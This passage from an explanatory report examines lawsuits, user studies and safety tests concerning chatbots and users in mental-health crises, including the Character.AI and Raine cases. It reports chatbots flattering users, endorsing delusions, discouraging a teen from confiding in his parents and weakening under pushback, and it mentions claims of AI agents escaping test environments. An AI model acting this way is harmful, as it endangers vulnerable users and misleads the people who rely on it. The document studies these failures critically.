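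That doesn't rule out pressure from investors, because competition also affects funding. If a rival's chatbot draws users from ChatGPT, OpenAI earns less and finds it harder to raise money, so a manager who worries about Google may also be worrying about the next funding round. Better evidence of investor pressure would be a funding contract that depended on user numbers, or a release date that moved when a round was about to close. Meta is a partial comparison because it could pay for its chatbots without venture funding, and its staff still approved rules that let the chatbots flirt with children.

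## Injury reports, lawsuits and studies of users

In 2021 two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, asked to release a chatbot they had helped build, and Google refused. They left, raised money elsewhere and launched Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters or imitations of famous ones. A fourteen-year-old user died by suicide in February 2024. That August, Google made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and rehired both men. This case fits the critics' argument more closely than any other, because investors seem to have paid for a kind of product that a more cautious company had refused to release.

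### Google's refusal and Character.AI's investors

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, gives the most detailed account. The order addressed whether a lawsuit by the boy's mother, Megan Garcia, could continue. At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's facts are true, so this is her version and no trial has tested it. She says Google cited its safety and fairness policies for the refusal, and that its employees had warned that people might read too much into a model's words because they are used to language coming from someone who means it and can answer for it. PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Shazeer left in frustration over the refusal, so the lawsuit isn't the only source for that part of the account.

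The founders left in November 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public a little under a year later. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), a statement to a Senate subcommittee, quotes Shazeer as saying he started the company to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1 billion, although it had no revenue. Garcia's complaint gives the amount raised as $193 million, which may include earlier funding.

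This history partly supports the critics. Google's employees had worried about people treating a chatbot as a person, which is close to what Garcia says happened to her son. But the company's caution no longer protected users once its engineers could leave and find investors willing to fund a launch.

But the large funding round is harder to blame for the launch, because Garcia's complaint dates it to May 2023, when Character.AI had already been open to the public for at least half a year. The money probably contributed more to growth than to the decision to release. Competition also changed Google's position. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, within four months of ChatGPT's launch, although it did not need venture capital.

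Google also supplied computing power to Character.AI, which its former engineers had founded. The arrangement began in May 2023, and in return Google received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can turn into shares. Garcia alleges that the product could not have existed without Google's chips. Google replies that it only invested in the company and supplied services, and that it neither made nor distributed the app. If Garcia is right, Google was willing to profit from another company's chatbot even though it refused to release one like it under its own name.

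Character.AI's investors received $88 a share in the 2024 deal, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round, according to The Batch's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. The deal came two months before Garcia filed her lawsuit. There is no evidence that the investors knew of the death, but they had their profit before any court could consider who should pay for the harm. This is how an externality can persist even where victims can sue.

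### What the Garcia case settled

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In his last conversation, a character he believed he loved urged him to "come home" to her.

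His mother sued in October 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, gave users a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge agreed that the company could raise its users' rights. But the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately.

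The judge also let Garcia treat the app as a product in her claims about its design, though courts generally don't treat ideas or expressions as products. She could argue that the app didn't check ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content and made characters imitate human hesitation. The claims against Google survived too, on the theories that it had supplied a defective component and had knowingly helped. The judge dismissed only a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

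None of this established that the app caused Sewell's death, and a court may never decide whether it did. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no terms or admission of liability in the filings. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

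The settlement amount is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it was large enough to make the next company more careful. A hypothetical payment of $10 million would be less than 0.4% of the Google deal, while one of $500 million would be nearly a fifth. Investors would draw very different lessons from these two amounts.

The lawsuits may have led Character.AI to change its product before they ended. In October 2025, about three years after its launch, and while facing several suits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats and introduce a new age-checking system. This is evidence that legal pressure can produce a safeguard, although the company described the change as putting teenagers' safety first. The families' lawyers feared that suddenly losing access could hurt some young users who had become attached to the chatbots.

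### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died. He had started using ChatGPT for homework help in September 2024, and by December he was telling it about suicidal thoughts. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content. His parents say that the company could see the danger and let the conversations continue, and that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them.

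Their original complaint also alleges that OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-4o when it did raised the company's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion and led to Adam's death. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Arshad he expected to prove that the rushed launch had raised the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars.

That will be difficult, because it requires estimating what OpenAI would have been worth if GPT-4o had come out some months later. Investors were paying more for AI companies generally, and ChatGPT was already popular, so much of the $214 billion rise would probably have happened anyway. But the critics' argument doesn't require the launch to have caused the rise. If executives shortened the tests because they expected an early launch to please investors, their motive would be the same even if they had misjudged the market.

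OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of the conversations showed his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company also said Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts had recurred for several years before he used it.

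The referrals show that the safeguard worked at least some of the time, but their number doesn't show whether the conversations did more harm than good. A chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in the next, and a user who has seen the same recommendation fifty times may no longer notice it. The order of the messages and what Adam did after reading them would be more informative than the totals.

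Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, which weakens the case that it caused his death. They also mean that he was the kind of user a crisis safeguard is supposed to help. ChatGPT could have made his death more likely without being the only cause, but neither side can test what would have happened in those seven months without it.

Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly drew him into conversations about suffering and death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If so, OpenAI can't point to an earlier illness as it did with Adam. But teenagers can hide distress from their families and the police, so the absence of a diagnosis doesn't prove that the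 chatbot caused his death.

This death occurred in spring 2026, long after GPT-4o had stopped being ChatGPT's default model. If the family's account is correct, the changes OpenAI made after Adam's death did not prevent a similar one.

### The lawsuits by December 2026

In February 2026 a California judge coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move and the Raine family opposed it. Coordination spares witnesses from testifying repeatedly and prevents contradictory rulings. It also slowed the families at first. The judge paused every case until the court system assigned one judge to all of them, and barred new motions over the documents each side must hand over. Those documents could contain the evidence of motive missing from the public record.

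By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That number doesn't measure the rate of injury. Publicity brings clients to lawyers, and a few firms have filed many of the suits. Months can also pass between a death and a lawsuit. Habib's father spent three months without information from the Lebanese authorities before he found American lawyers, so the count will miss many families who never find a lawyer.

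The main legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product may have to pay damages even if it took reasonable care, while a service provider usually has to pay only if it was careless. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Garcia ruling helps the families, but it comes from a federal court in Florida, so it doesn't bind a California judge.

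Even if ChatGPT is a product, the families may have to identify what was wrong with its design. That is unusually hard with a language model, because no engineer wrote the sentence that did the harm. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses certain words. The families can answer that they object to broader design choices, such as long-term memory and flattery, which OpenAI can change. GPT-5 may help their case, because it is less flattering than its predecessor, which suggests that a safer design was possible.

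The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted by JURIST, opposes strict liability for AI. He argues that courts see the injured person but not the many people the technology helps, so liability without fault could discourage systems that do more good than harm. This is a serious objection to making companies pay for every injury, but a weaker one to making them pay when a known and affordable safeguard was missing.

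Other private suits concern different harms. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff who was ill before his conversations with ChatGPT and says they made his illness worse. Two other plaintiffs represented by Tech Justice Law say the chatbot drove them into psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), from which they are recovering.

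Some cases involve violence against other people. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The ruling was about whether a similar case in state court should block the federal one, so it is weak evidence on the merits (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

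State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a suit, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. Oregon has sued too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. They cite its age ratings and its unfulfilled promise of more computing power for safety research as examples of a false appearance of safety. They also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

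A state that sues OpenAI over misleading claims can focus on what the company knew and what it told parents, and may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. That could make these cases easier to win than the families' cases, but a victory would show less about how much harm the chatbot did.

| Who sued | Main accusation | How far the case depends on a chatbot having caused an injury |
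|---|---|---|
| Families and users in San Francisco | Defective design and negligence | Heavily |
| Eight states, October 2026 | Misleading claims about safety, misuse of children's data | Less, since the claims themselves are at issue |
| A plaintiff in the Florida State shooting case | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | Heavily, and on whether OpenAI could have foreseen it |
| Public Citizen and others, November 2026 | Developing AI that companies can't control | Hardly at all |

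In the last suit in the table, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations asked a California court on 12 November to halt further development by five leading AI companies (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). The opening pages of first plaintiff Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) discuss AI agents that escaped test environments and executives' own warnings of catastrophe. They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, insurance would have trouble restraining companies in the cases where Trout expected it to help most. The suit is evidence of public alarm about AI, but it does not add to the count of people chatbots have hurt.

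### Counting people in distress

Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental-health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. JCOTS, citing the newspaper, puts the number of cases at over 50. Reporters can read the conversations and interview relatives, which helps them trace how a delusion grows over weeks of agreement from the chatbot. But these cases are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, because nobody knows how many others never reached a reporter.

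In a 2026 paper, Danish psychiatrists Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched more systematically, looking for mentions of chatbots in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. They found 38 whose use appeared to have had harmful consequences, such as stronger delusions. The total number of patients is known, but the count of 38 is probably too low because a doctor who doesn't ask about chatbots won't write anything down. The records also can't show what would have happened to those patients without a chatbot.

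In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. JURIST reports a second estimate from the same month, that about 1.2 million users a week, or 0.15%, discuss suicide with the chatbot.

These figures show that a great many users are in distress, but not how many were harmed by ChatGPT. Some people would develop psychosis or mania without using a chatbot, and many of them now have ChatGPT on their phones. If 0.07% of all adults showed such signs in an ordinary week, 560,000 ChatGPT users would show them even if the chatbot had no effect. If the ordinary figure were 0.05%, about 160,000 cases would need another explanation, which could be that ChatGPT makes people ill or that ill people use it more.

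Because signs of psychosis or mania are rare among users, OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% is very sensitive to detection errors. If 400,000 users really had such signs and OpenAI's method found 80% of them, it would correctly flag 320,000. If it also wrongly flagged only 0.03% of everyone else, that would add about 240,000 people, and more than two-fifths of the 560,000 flagged users would be mistakes. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's real ones may be better or worse.

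The estimate also leaves people out. Someone who has stopped seeing friends may never write anything that looks like mania. Other users may fall ill after the week in question, or never mention their illness to the chatbot. The number of people ChatGPT has harmed could therefore be higher or lower than 560,000.

The figure is still a useful measure of exposure. A company that knows over a million people a week discuss suicide with its product can't reasonably treat crisis conversations as a rare misuse. If a safeguard failed for 1% of those people, about 12,000 people a week would get a bad response. That is a strong reason to test the safeguard well, whatever brought those people to the chatbot.

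### Heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published two linked papers in March 2025. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang and colleagues surveyed over 4,000 users and used software to look for signs of emotion in more than three million conversations. A small group of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The heaviest users also reported more signs of dependence on the chatbot.

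The second paper, by Fang and colleagues, describes a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have been alike at the start, apart from chance, so later differences between them probably come from the chatbot.

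The results of those assignments were mixed and don't support a simple rule that warm or intimate chatbots are worse. Voice users seemed at first to be less lonely and less dependent than text users, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with a free choice of topic, but tended to reduce dependence.

In the trial, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, the result that newspapers and lawyers find most striking. But participants chose how much to use it, so this part of the trial, like an ordinary survey, cannot show whether heavier use caused these differences. A break-up, for example, could make someone feel lonely, see fewer people and spend the evening talking to ChatGPT. Loneliness could also lead people to use the chatbot more, or the chatbot could take up time they would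 have spent with friends. Each of these explanations may be true for different people.

The researchers asked participants about loneliness at the start, so they could adjust for how lonely people already were. That adjustment can't account for later events, such as a break-up in the second week.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it allowed comparisons between kinds of ChatGPT but not between using ChatGPT and using no chatbot. Suppose lonely people start using a companion app and their average score on a loneliness scale falls from 60 to 50 in a month. If similar people without the app fall from 60 to 52, because bad spells often pass, the app accounts for only 2 of the 10 points. If they fall to 45 instead, the app has slowed its users' recovery, even though those users feel better than before.

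### Trials that found benefits

Some studies do have such comparisons, and several favour chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, published in 2025, the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas (not the Character.AI co-founder) and three colleagues compared talking to an AI companion with other activities. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. People also underestimated how much it would help them. In another experiment, the benefit recurred each day for a week.

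A week is too short to show whether people start to neglect their friends. The experiments also measured how people felt around the time of a conversation, which doesn't show whether the chatbots are good for them in the long run. But critics who say that companion chatbots offer only manipulation have to explain why lonely people felt better.

There is also evidence that chatbots can help people who are ill. In a trial published in 2025, Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. They gave some of them the chatbot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. The chatbot group improved more, and depressive symptoms among its users with depression fell by about half on average. Clinical experts had helped to build Therabot, and staff monitored its messages for safety problems, so the trial is better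 evidence about chatbots with careful safeguards than about Character.AI or ChatGPT. Comparison with a waiting list can also make a treatment look more effective than it is, because the people waiting know they are getting nothing.

A larger trial from December 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, is less encouraging. Kirk and colleagues studied 3,532 people and varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but showed more signs of attachment and a greater desire for future AI companionship. A month of extensive use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

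The trial gives some experimental support to the critics' argument about engagement metrics. If people can want a chatbot more while enjoying it less, frequent return visits are poor evidence that it is good for them. OpenAI's A/B test of HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT, counted return visits and users' preferences, and would have missed such a difference. The trial doesn't show that companies use these metrics because of investors.

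A chatbot might make a million lonely people slightly happier and also help to drive a few hundred into delusions. None of these trials could have detected the second effect. If 0.07% of people showed signs of psychosis or mania, a trial with 981 participants would include fewer than one of them on average, and researchers often exclude high-risk people, for good ethical reasons.

The companies could do much better, because every A/B test they run is already a randomised trial on their users. A test with 10,000 people in each group is too small to reveal a 50% increase in signs of psychosis or mania. With ten million in each group, the same increase would mean about 10,500 cases instead of 7,000, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. ChatGPT has enough users for this, and OpenAI now has a way to look for the signs. OpenAI could give a new memory feature or personality to half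 of a large group for a few weeks, and count signs of crisis as well as return visits before releasing it to everyone.

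## Tests and expert ratings of chatbot safeguards

Only a chatbot company can run a randomised trial on twenty million of its users, so outsiders usually test its safeguards by posing as people in distress and judging the replies. These tests suggest that leading chatbots now respond better to plain statements about suicide than they did in early 2025. But chatbots still often miss hints of suicidal thoughts, and a new version can be worse than the one before it.

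### How the tests work

In the simplest test, researchers send a chatbot one message, such as a request for methods of self-harm, and check whether it refuses. They can easily repeat this on every new version. But people in trouble often reveal it gradually, so newer tests use whole conversations, in which the user's messages come from a person, a fixed script or another AI model.

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab had an AI model write all of the user's messages beforehand. Every chatbot received the same messages, but the imaginary user got worse whatever the chatbot replied. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model play a teenager who responded to the chatbot. This is closer to real life, but two chatbots may end up in different conversations. To isolate the effect of the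 teenager's behaviour, they copied a conversation at a chosen point and continued each copy with a different message, such as accepting or refusing an offer of help.

Mock and her co-authors produced 32,555 conversations, too many for clinicians to read, so another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded them. Ten clinicians checked its work on 30 conversations. It matched their majority view 91% of the time, but most of those judgements were about whether a safety rule applied. For the 58 replies that needed a grade, agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A gap of two or three percentage points between chatbots is therefore little evidence of a real difference, though a gap of thirty probably reflects one.

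### GPT-5 and the model it replaced

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, a few months after withdrawing its most flattering update. The New York Times reported that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to compare the two models. They found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental-health problems but poor at noticing harmful patterns over many exchanges.

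The same partners published a broader test that November. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports tests of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI on 13 mental-health conditions, using single messages and long conversations. Replies to explicit talk of suicide had improved significantly. But all four chatbots missed signs of other conditions, including psychosis and eating disorders, and the testers advised teenagers not to use any of them for emotional support. Their "unacceptable" rating is based on what they considered safe enough for a teenager, so it doesn't measure how much better GPT-5 was than GPT-4o.

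Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT laboratory that had studied heavy ChatGPT users with OpenAI found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises, though it still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Archiwaranguprok's simulations, from the same laboratory, are consistent with that account. The researchers turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, sex and income, and four models produced 157,054 replies.

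A fifth model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely. GPT-5's replies made harm less likely 86.7% of the time on average across six kinds of harm, but only 71.6% of the time for addiction. GPT-4o wasn't one of the four models tested, so the results can't be used to measure how much GPT-5 improved on it. GPT-5-mini is also closely related to GPT-5 and might have favoured its style.

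Addiction may be a weak spot partly because few researchers study it. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten about threats to users' thinking or mental health.

Four other sources compared ChatGPT models directly, and their findings conflict. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that experts found 39% fewer undesired replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, found more harmful replies from GPT-5, according to Futurism. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found that one safeguard had improved while another had declined, and *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found higher rates of harmful replies from GPT-5's successors.

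| Measure | Earlier model | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies meeting OpenAI's guidelines in hard mental-health conversations | 27% (first GPT-5) | 92% (GPT-5, October 2025) | Better |
| Harmful replies in CCDH's test | 43% (GPT-4o) | 53% (GPT-5) | Worse |
| Crisis detection, out of 10 | 8.03 (GPT-4o) | 8.95 (GPT-5-mini) | Better |
| Safety of advice, out of 10 | 9.79 (GPT-4o) | 9.28 (GPT-5-mini) | Worse |
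| Harmful replies about self-harm and suicide | 12% (GPT-5) | 29% (GPT-5.2) | Worse |

CCDH counted 63 harmful replies out of 120 from GPT-5 and 52 out of 120 from GPT-4o, which is weak evidence that GPT-5 was less safe. If the two models were equally safe and each reply were independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. OpenAI objected that the test missed improvements the company had made to ChatGPT in early October. The objection is fair for ChatGPT as it stood when CCDH published, but OpenAI's own score of 27% suggests that the first GPT-5 had serious faults, and people had been using it for about two months.

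The rise from 27% to 92% also calls for caution, because OpenAI wrote the guidelines and chose the conversations. When a company adjusts a model until it passes a particular test, the model's score can improve more than its safety outside the test.

The last row is the strongest evidence against steady progress. The share of harmful replies about self-harm and suicide rose from 12% with GPT-5 to 44% with GPT-5.1, then fell to 29% with GPT-5.2. The three versions ranked in the same order on eating disorders and substance abuse. A good result for one version is therefore a poor guide to the next, and a test result can go out of date within months.

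### Why long conversations are harder

In October, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT a "high risk" for teenagers. It found that the chatbot's safeguards worked well in short exchanges but weakened in long ones, especially when a teenager built an elaborate scenario or tried out different personas.

One explanation is that a language model builds each reply from the conversation so far, along with the company's standing instructions. If those instructions run to 1,000 words, they make up half of the text once the user and chatbot have written 1,000 words, but only 2% once they have written 50,000. By then the next reply has to fit a long story that the user has told and the chatbot has mostly gone along with.

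A chatbot's agreement with a user can also build on itself, because a chatbot that has repeatedly accepted a false premise would have to contradict its earlier replies to reject it. *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (Nolan, 2026) describes tests of six leading models by mpathic, a company founded by clinical psychologists. When a simulated user held a doubtful belief, the most common harmful behaviour was to endorse it or build on it without enough scrutiny.

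A chatbot can fail in a long conversation even if its safeguards don't weaken. If each reply has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is 18% over 20 replies and 87% over 200. To show that safeguards weaken, a test has to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in a conversation.

User pressure also matters, and the evidence for it is better. Mock and her co-authors compared copies of the same conversation in which the teenager either accepted a chatbot's refusal or pushed back. Pushing back raised the rate of improper mental-health diagnoses by 11.8 percentage points, of help with substance misuse by 11.9 and of medication advice by 9.7. The copies were identical up to that point, so length can't explain the difference, though long conversations do give a user more chances to push back.

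The MIT simulations seem to contradict all this, because GPT-5's replies helped 76.4% of the time in the first stage of a crisis and 93.0% in the fourth. But the scripted user's distress also became more severe at each stage, and severe distress is probably easier to recognise. The results are therefore better evidence of how GPT-5 responds to hints and obvious emergencies than of how conversation length affects its replies.

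It is unclear whether newer models have fixed the problem. City AM's *ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that the updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer conversations. But that November, Common Sense Media and the Stanford psychiatrists still saw performance fall sharply in long conversations. The models in Mock's study, from about a year later, also gave way under pressure.

The simulations were also all much shorter than the worst real cases. Mock's conversations stopped after 20 exchanges, and the MIT scripts averaged about 19 user messages. Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a great mathematical discovery, talked to ChatGPT for more than 300 hours over three weeks.

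### Eighteen chatbots and a simulated teenager

Mock's study, published in November 2026 by researchers at Stanford and the testing company Vals AI, is the most detailed recent comparison. Twelve clinicians helped design it and wrote 106 situations, which the team expanded into 983 versions. The team tested 18 models on these versions twice, once with no added instructions and once with a prompt stating that the user was 13 to 17 and that safety came first. A judge marked the replies against 22 criteria.

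The prompt reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, and failures to keep romantic or sexual boundaries fell from 26% to 5%. But the models failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time with or without the prompt, which suggests that telling a model to stop doing something works better than telling it to notice something.

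Even on emotional dependence, most of the improvement was from "fail" to "partly met". With the prompt, the share of replies graded "partly met" rose from 42% to 67%, while the share fully meeting the standard rose from about 4% to 18%.

The overall rates count a model as failing a criterion in a situation if it failed in any of about nine versions of that situation, so they are higher than the chance that a given conversation goes wrong. If a model failed each version 5% of the time, independently, it would fail at least one of nine about 37% of the time. This is a reasonable way to look for unreliable safeguards, but a parent who read 43.3% as the risk in one chat would overestimate it.

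For nine of the models, the researchers could also read the model's reasoning before each reply. When a model overlooked a risk, the reply failed 66% of the time. When it noted the risk but didn't plan everything the situation called for, the reply failed 58% of the time, compared with 14% when the plan was complete. In 6% of cases, a model noted the risk but chose to skip or delay a required step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. A suicidal teenager who refuses help still needs it, although holding back may be tactful with an ordinary problem.

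The differences between models don't follow their makers' wealth. Without the prompt, the failure rate ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, made by one of the richest companies in the world. With the prompt, Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest rate, 7.5%, on a setting that uses extra computing power for each reply. Free users may not get such a setting, so the cost of serving them could affect their safety even if the company's researchers have done good work. The prompt itself costs almost nothing, so a lack of money would hardly explain why a company left out one like it.

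An earlier test also found that models generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that mpathic ran six models through 300 role plays about suicide. Fifty clinicians designed the role plays, which were each 10 to 15 turns long. AI labs pay mpathic for its work, so it has some interest in finding problems that clinicians can fix, but Mock's group found the same weakness independently.

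### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

OpenAI announced a teenage version of ChatGPT on 18 August 2026, promising stronger protections, alerts to parents and less friend-like behaviour. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed, and some got worse.

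In 2025, Common Sense Media's testers found that alerts to parents often arrived more than 24 hours late. In 2026, its testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived.

The chatbot also largely stopped ending its replies with follow-up questions but still used other language that invited teenagers to stay, even in a crisis, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. For instance, if alerts depend on signals that build up over weeks, new accounts might not trigger them. But parents would reasonably expect an alert the first time their child mentions suicide.

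ChatGPT's "high risk" rating from October 2025 isn't comparable with the "unacceptable risk" rating it received a year later. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* explains that the new assessment combines two earlier testing plans, one of which, on mental-health support, had already led to an "unacceptable" rating in 2025. The prompts from before and after the launch are better evidence of a trend than the ratings.

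### What companion apps told the Australian regulator

Most of these tests concern general assistants. The best evidence on companion apps' safeguards comes from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which sent legal notices to four companies in October 2025. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports their answers, which cover July to September 2025.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
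|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working on trust and safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 dedicated, out of 7 |
| Checked users' messages for self-harm | On all models | On some models | On none | On half of its models |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the four had robust age checks. Chub AI ran entirely on models that volunteers had adapted and published, and it checked none of their output for harmful material. The MIT simulations included one such model, Euryale, which is popular for companions and role-play. Its replies helped only 25.8% of the time, and for addiction they made things worse 74.2% of the time.

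These findings complicate the critics' causal claim. The largest of the four companies had the most safeguards and the smallest had hardly any, as we would expect if more money led to more safeguards. But four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Character.AI was also facing lawsuits over children's deaths, which gave it a reason to act that the others may not have had.

eSafety relied on the companies' answers and didn't test their products. The answers don't always agree with its findings. It lists Chai among the apps that didn't direct users to help, yet Chai told it that a special model gave people "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". A tester with a Chai account could have tried to settle the matter in an afternoon.

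Companion apps are also less popular than the attention they receive suggests. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, while eSafety was talking to companies about protecting children and about two weeks before it issued formal notices. After the notices, Chai ended free access in Australia, and Character.AI closed its chat to Australian minors. eSafety's scrutiny may have had some effect before it imposed any penalty.

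### What experts believe about speed and safety

Product tests can find a weak safeguard but can't show why it is weak. Researchers can ask experts about causes, but the answers are opinions. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds, so they can change their minds without deferring to anyone's reputation. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

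The experts considered 24 risks, but each rated the severity only of those in their own field. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was. "Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest score. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if companies and governments added no new precautions. With practical, affordable precautions, their average estimate fell to about 7%.

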